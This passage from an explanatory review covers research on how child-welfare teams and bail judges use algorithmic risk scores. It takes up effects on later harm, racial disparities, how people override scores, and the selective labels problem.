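Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams effort by summing up some families' long records in one number, which left more time to consider what the number did not cover. Notes from the meetings offer some support for this. When teams had the score, they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (*p* = 0.059). They were 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" and "prior" (*p* = 0.039), which may mean they were comparing the latest report with the family's past.

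Counts of such words are a crude measure of what a team was thinking. The other main evidence is that nearly all the benefit came in complex cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This fits the explanation, but children in those cases also suffered more harm without the score, so there was more harm to prevent. The trial also can't show whether the number itself mattered, because seeing any score, high or low, might have reminded the team to think about the family's history.

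### The teams compared with the score alone

The trial had no group in which the score alone determined which children were investigated, because the law would not allow it. Grimon and Mills instead used the children in the group without the score to estimate what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% with the highest scores.

| Team without the score | Score alone | How the researchers estimated later harm |
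|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Would investigate | Used the harm that occurred |
| Did not investigate | Would not investigate | Used the harm that occurred |
| Investigated | Would not investigate | Assumed the child would have been no worse off without the visit |
| Did not investigate | Would investigate | Subtracted an assumed benefit from the harm that occurred, down to a minimum of no hospital visits |

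The third row favors the score, because a child who lost a visit might well have come to harm. The result also depends on the assumed benefit in the fourth row. The researchers assumed this benefit was the same for every child and tested a wide range of values. Teams with the score did better than this best case for the score alone unless an investigation reduced harm by more than about 1 SD, which the researchers consider unrealistic. For comparison, children whom officials removed from home had a harm index only about half an SD higher than that of other children.

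However, the difference between the teams and the best case for the score was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm were complementary, and their evidence makes that likely but does not prove it. Complementarity would be an exception to the average loss across human-AI experiments. The comparison also applies only to this score, which uses past records to predict removals. A model that predicted harm directly might do better alone.

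A less drastic alternative is to require investigation above a certain score, as Allegheny County did with its flag. Without the software, children who scored 20 but whom teams did not investigate went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 SD above average, so a mandatory rule could have helped many of them. With the software, the figure was only 0.1 SD, so teams had apparently already found most of the children whom such a rule would have caught. The difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07).

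### Racial disparities

In the Colorado trial, the score seems to have reduced the racial gap in investigations, although critics fear that software trained on past decisions will direct still more investigations at Black and poor families. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the software investigated about 27% of those who were not Black, and the rate for Black children was 43 percentage points higher in the main regression (the paper's text says 60). With the software, this gap almost disappeared. Perhaps a low score led teams to compare a Black child with other low-risk children rather than with a stereotype.

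This finding needs a larger trial. Only 170 of the children were Black, and some groups in the comparison contained as few as 23 children. The gap shrank less, and the change was not statistically significant, when the researchers added hospital records of race or used the full 1–20 score as they had planned. Across all scores, the gap shrank by 13 points, which could also be due to chance.

Differences in later harm between groups also appeared to narrow, by 55% to 82% for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which the researchers later traced to an error in their use of a statistical command.

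In Allegheny County, the racial gap in investigations stayed about the same after the county introduced the software. Workers investigated 68% of calls involving Black children and 59% of other calls before the change, and 62% and 53% afterwards. If the county had investigated only the calls with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. Workers' decisions were more equal than that because they took other things into account. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the score more readily for one racial group than another.

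In both counties, people using the score produced smaller gaps between groups than the score alone would have. A smaller gap is not always fairer, since the groups may differ in how much danger their children face. Grimon and Mills partly address this for Hispanic and low-income children, who would have been investigated more often if decisions had followed the score alone. They found no sign that the additional investigations would have reduced harm in these groups.

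### Middling and extreme scores

Researchers seldom hear professionals discuss an AI's advice while making a decision. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues obtained recordings of 41 meetings of child welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar score. The teams discussed 207 reports, spending about 12 minutes on each, and could see the score for a random subset of the reports.

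Teams took notice of very high and very low scores but found middling scores useless. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were later removed from home, but nobody discussed it. The percentage might have been easier to interpret than the score, since teams could have agreed on a level of risk that justified a visit.

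When an extreme score matched the team's view, workers welcomed it and moved on. When it didn't, they usually argued that it must be wrong because it put too much weight on old events, or could not reflect a recent divorce or the help a family was already getting. These objections were often sensible, but workers never questioned a score that matched their view, and some misunderstood what went into it. For example, some attributed high scores to a parent's criminal record, which the software did not use.

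Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports where the score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided against investigating an allegation of physical abuse, but after it saw a score of 16, a worker asked her colleagues to reconsider some unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led workers to alert colleagues who were already reviewing an earlier report about the same child. Across all the reports, scores were not significantly associated with decisions. The workers knew that researchers were recording them, and they had only just begun to use the software, so they may have behaved differently later.

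These teams seem to have used the score much less than those in the trial by Grimon and Mills. Timing may be part of the reason. In Douglas County, teams looked up the score after discussing the report and reaching a provisional decision. In the other county, they looked it up after someone read out the allegation but before they decided. The veterinary radiologists who decided before seeing an AI's advice rarely changed their answers either. But a score seen after the discussion could also hardly have guided it. No one has tested the two orders against each other in child protection. A larger trial in Douglas County can't answer the question, because disruption from COVID-19 and the way it assigned the score left it unable to detect effects on children's health.

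Workers may also lose interest in a score over time. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, only morning teams could see the score. They estimate that the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some other families to a gentler kind of assessment, but these effects faded. The evidence is weak because they could not tell which meetings held before the software arrived had taken place in the morning. After its introduction, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, but some of that gap may have existed before. Vaithianathan's research centre also builds such scores.

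### Discussion as a safeguard

In a team, one person can notice what another has missed, and someone who wants to follow a score has to persuade the rest. Grimon and Mills think this may have contributed to their results, but teams made every decision in their trial, so they could not compare teams with individuals. Larger teams did not clearly reduce harm more than smaller ones. They did reduce some differences between groups of children more, although the agency had not assigned team sizes at random.

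The Douglas County recordings suggest that discussion protects better against following a wrong score than against dismissing a useful one. The worker who returned to the unexplained cuts used the score to persuade her colleagues, but more often colleagues helped each other find reasons to disregard it. The radiologists in Stockholm who discussed mammograms together also called back few of the women whom only the AI had flagged. A team could counter this habit by having one member argue for the score whenever it disagreed with the group, though none of these studies tested that.

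### Bail and the selective labels problem

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions. In many courts, the judge first sees a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Reformers hoped these scores would sharply reduce the number of people in jail, as simulations had predicted. Fogliato and colleagues report that studies of scores in actual use have rarely found such reductions, largely because judges differ so much in how closely they follow the scores.

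Researchers cannot easily tell whether a judge is right to override a score, because they see outcomes only for people the judge releases. They call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and a judge releases 60 and detains 40. Police later arrest 9 of the 60 (15%) for a new crime. If the other 40 were just like them, releasing everyone would have led to 15 arrests. But the judge may have detained those 40 because of something the score did not include, such as threats to a witness. If 40% of them would have been arrested, releasing everyone would have led to 25 arrests. The court's records would be the same in either case, although the detentions would have prevented 6 arrests in the first and 16 in the second.

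A breast screening programme has the same difficulty with women it does not recall, but it can wait for interval cancers to appear. A court has no way to find out what a detained person would have done if released. In child protection, some outcomes are recorded without an investigation and others are not. Hospital records cover all children, whether or not anyone investigated, so Grimon and Mills could measure later harm in both groups. The Allegheny researchers could see whether a family needed services only if a worker had investigated.

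*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2023) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. Preliminary results showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There was tentative evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. As Grimon and Mills point out, the trial covered only one judge, so it provides little evidence of how others would respond.

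Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared many judges with an algorithm in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022). Courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges release far more people than others. The researchers could therefore use the people released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most of these did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events in a defendant's past.

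The comparison measures overrides by whether defendants went on to misbehave, which is what the algorithm was built to predict. A judge who releases a risky defendant so that the defendant can keep a job or look after children may count as mistaken on that measure, even if the decision was reasonable. This objection is weaker for the many judges whose overrides looked random, unless their other aims happened to be unrelated to risk.

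Judges can also use the same score unevenly, so even a score that treated everyone alike could increase racial gaps in detention. Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, which De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, found that the gap between Black and White defendants' detention rates grew after the state introduced a score. Judges in counties with more White residents followed the score's recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

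De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of Maryland courts by Bushway and colleagues, in which officials had miscalculated some recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but went along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. The Allegheny workers did nearly the reverse, since they investigated many families with wrongly low scores and may have followed some mistaken flags. The difference may be partly due to what each group could check, and partly to their attitudes to the two kinds of error. An agency that misses an abused child faces public outrage, which gives its staff a reason to distrust a low score.

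### What the person knows that the score does not

| Who decides | What the algorithm uses | What the person can add |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline workers | Family records, some of them wrongly retrieved | The call and the correct records |
| Colorado teams | Family records | The new allegation, custody arrangements and help the family already has |
| Bail judges in Dane County | Age and criminal history | Details of the alleged offence and arguments in court |
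| Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment | The X-ray | The clinical history, when they had it |

The child-protection workers had the clearest advantage over their software because they could consider the new allegation, which the software did not use and which is often the most important fact in the case. The radiologists had much less to add, which may be why the AI's probabilities did not help them on average.

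But additional information doesn't guarantee good overrides. Bail judges also know things the algorithm doesn't, and most of those Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied still overrode it badly. A vivid detail about a defendant may affect a judge's decision even if it does little to predict risk. Judges also decide alone and never learn that someone they detained would have caused no trouble. The settings differ in too many ways to show which of these factors matters most.

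Grimon and Mills suggest that developers might deliberately withhold some information from an algorithm so that its users know what to contribute, though this could make it less accurate. Newer AI could read the text of an allegation as well as the family's records, which might improve its predictions. But a worker who saw a high score would then find it harder to tell whether it reflected the family's past or an alarming sentence she had just read in the allegation. If she treated the score as separate evidence, she would count that sentence twice, as the radiologists seem to have done with the shadows on their X-rays.
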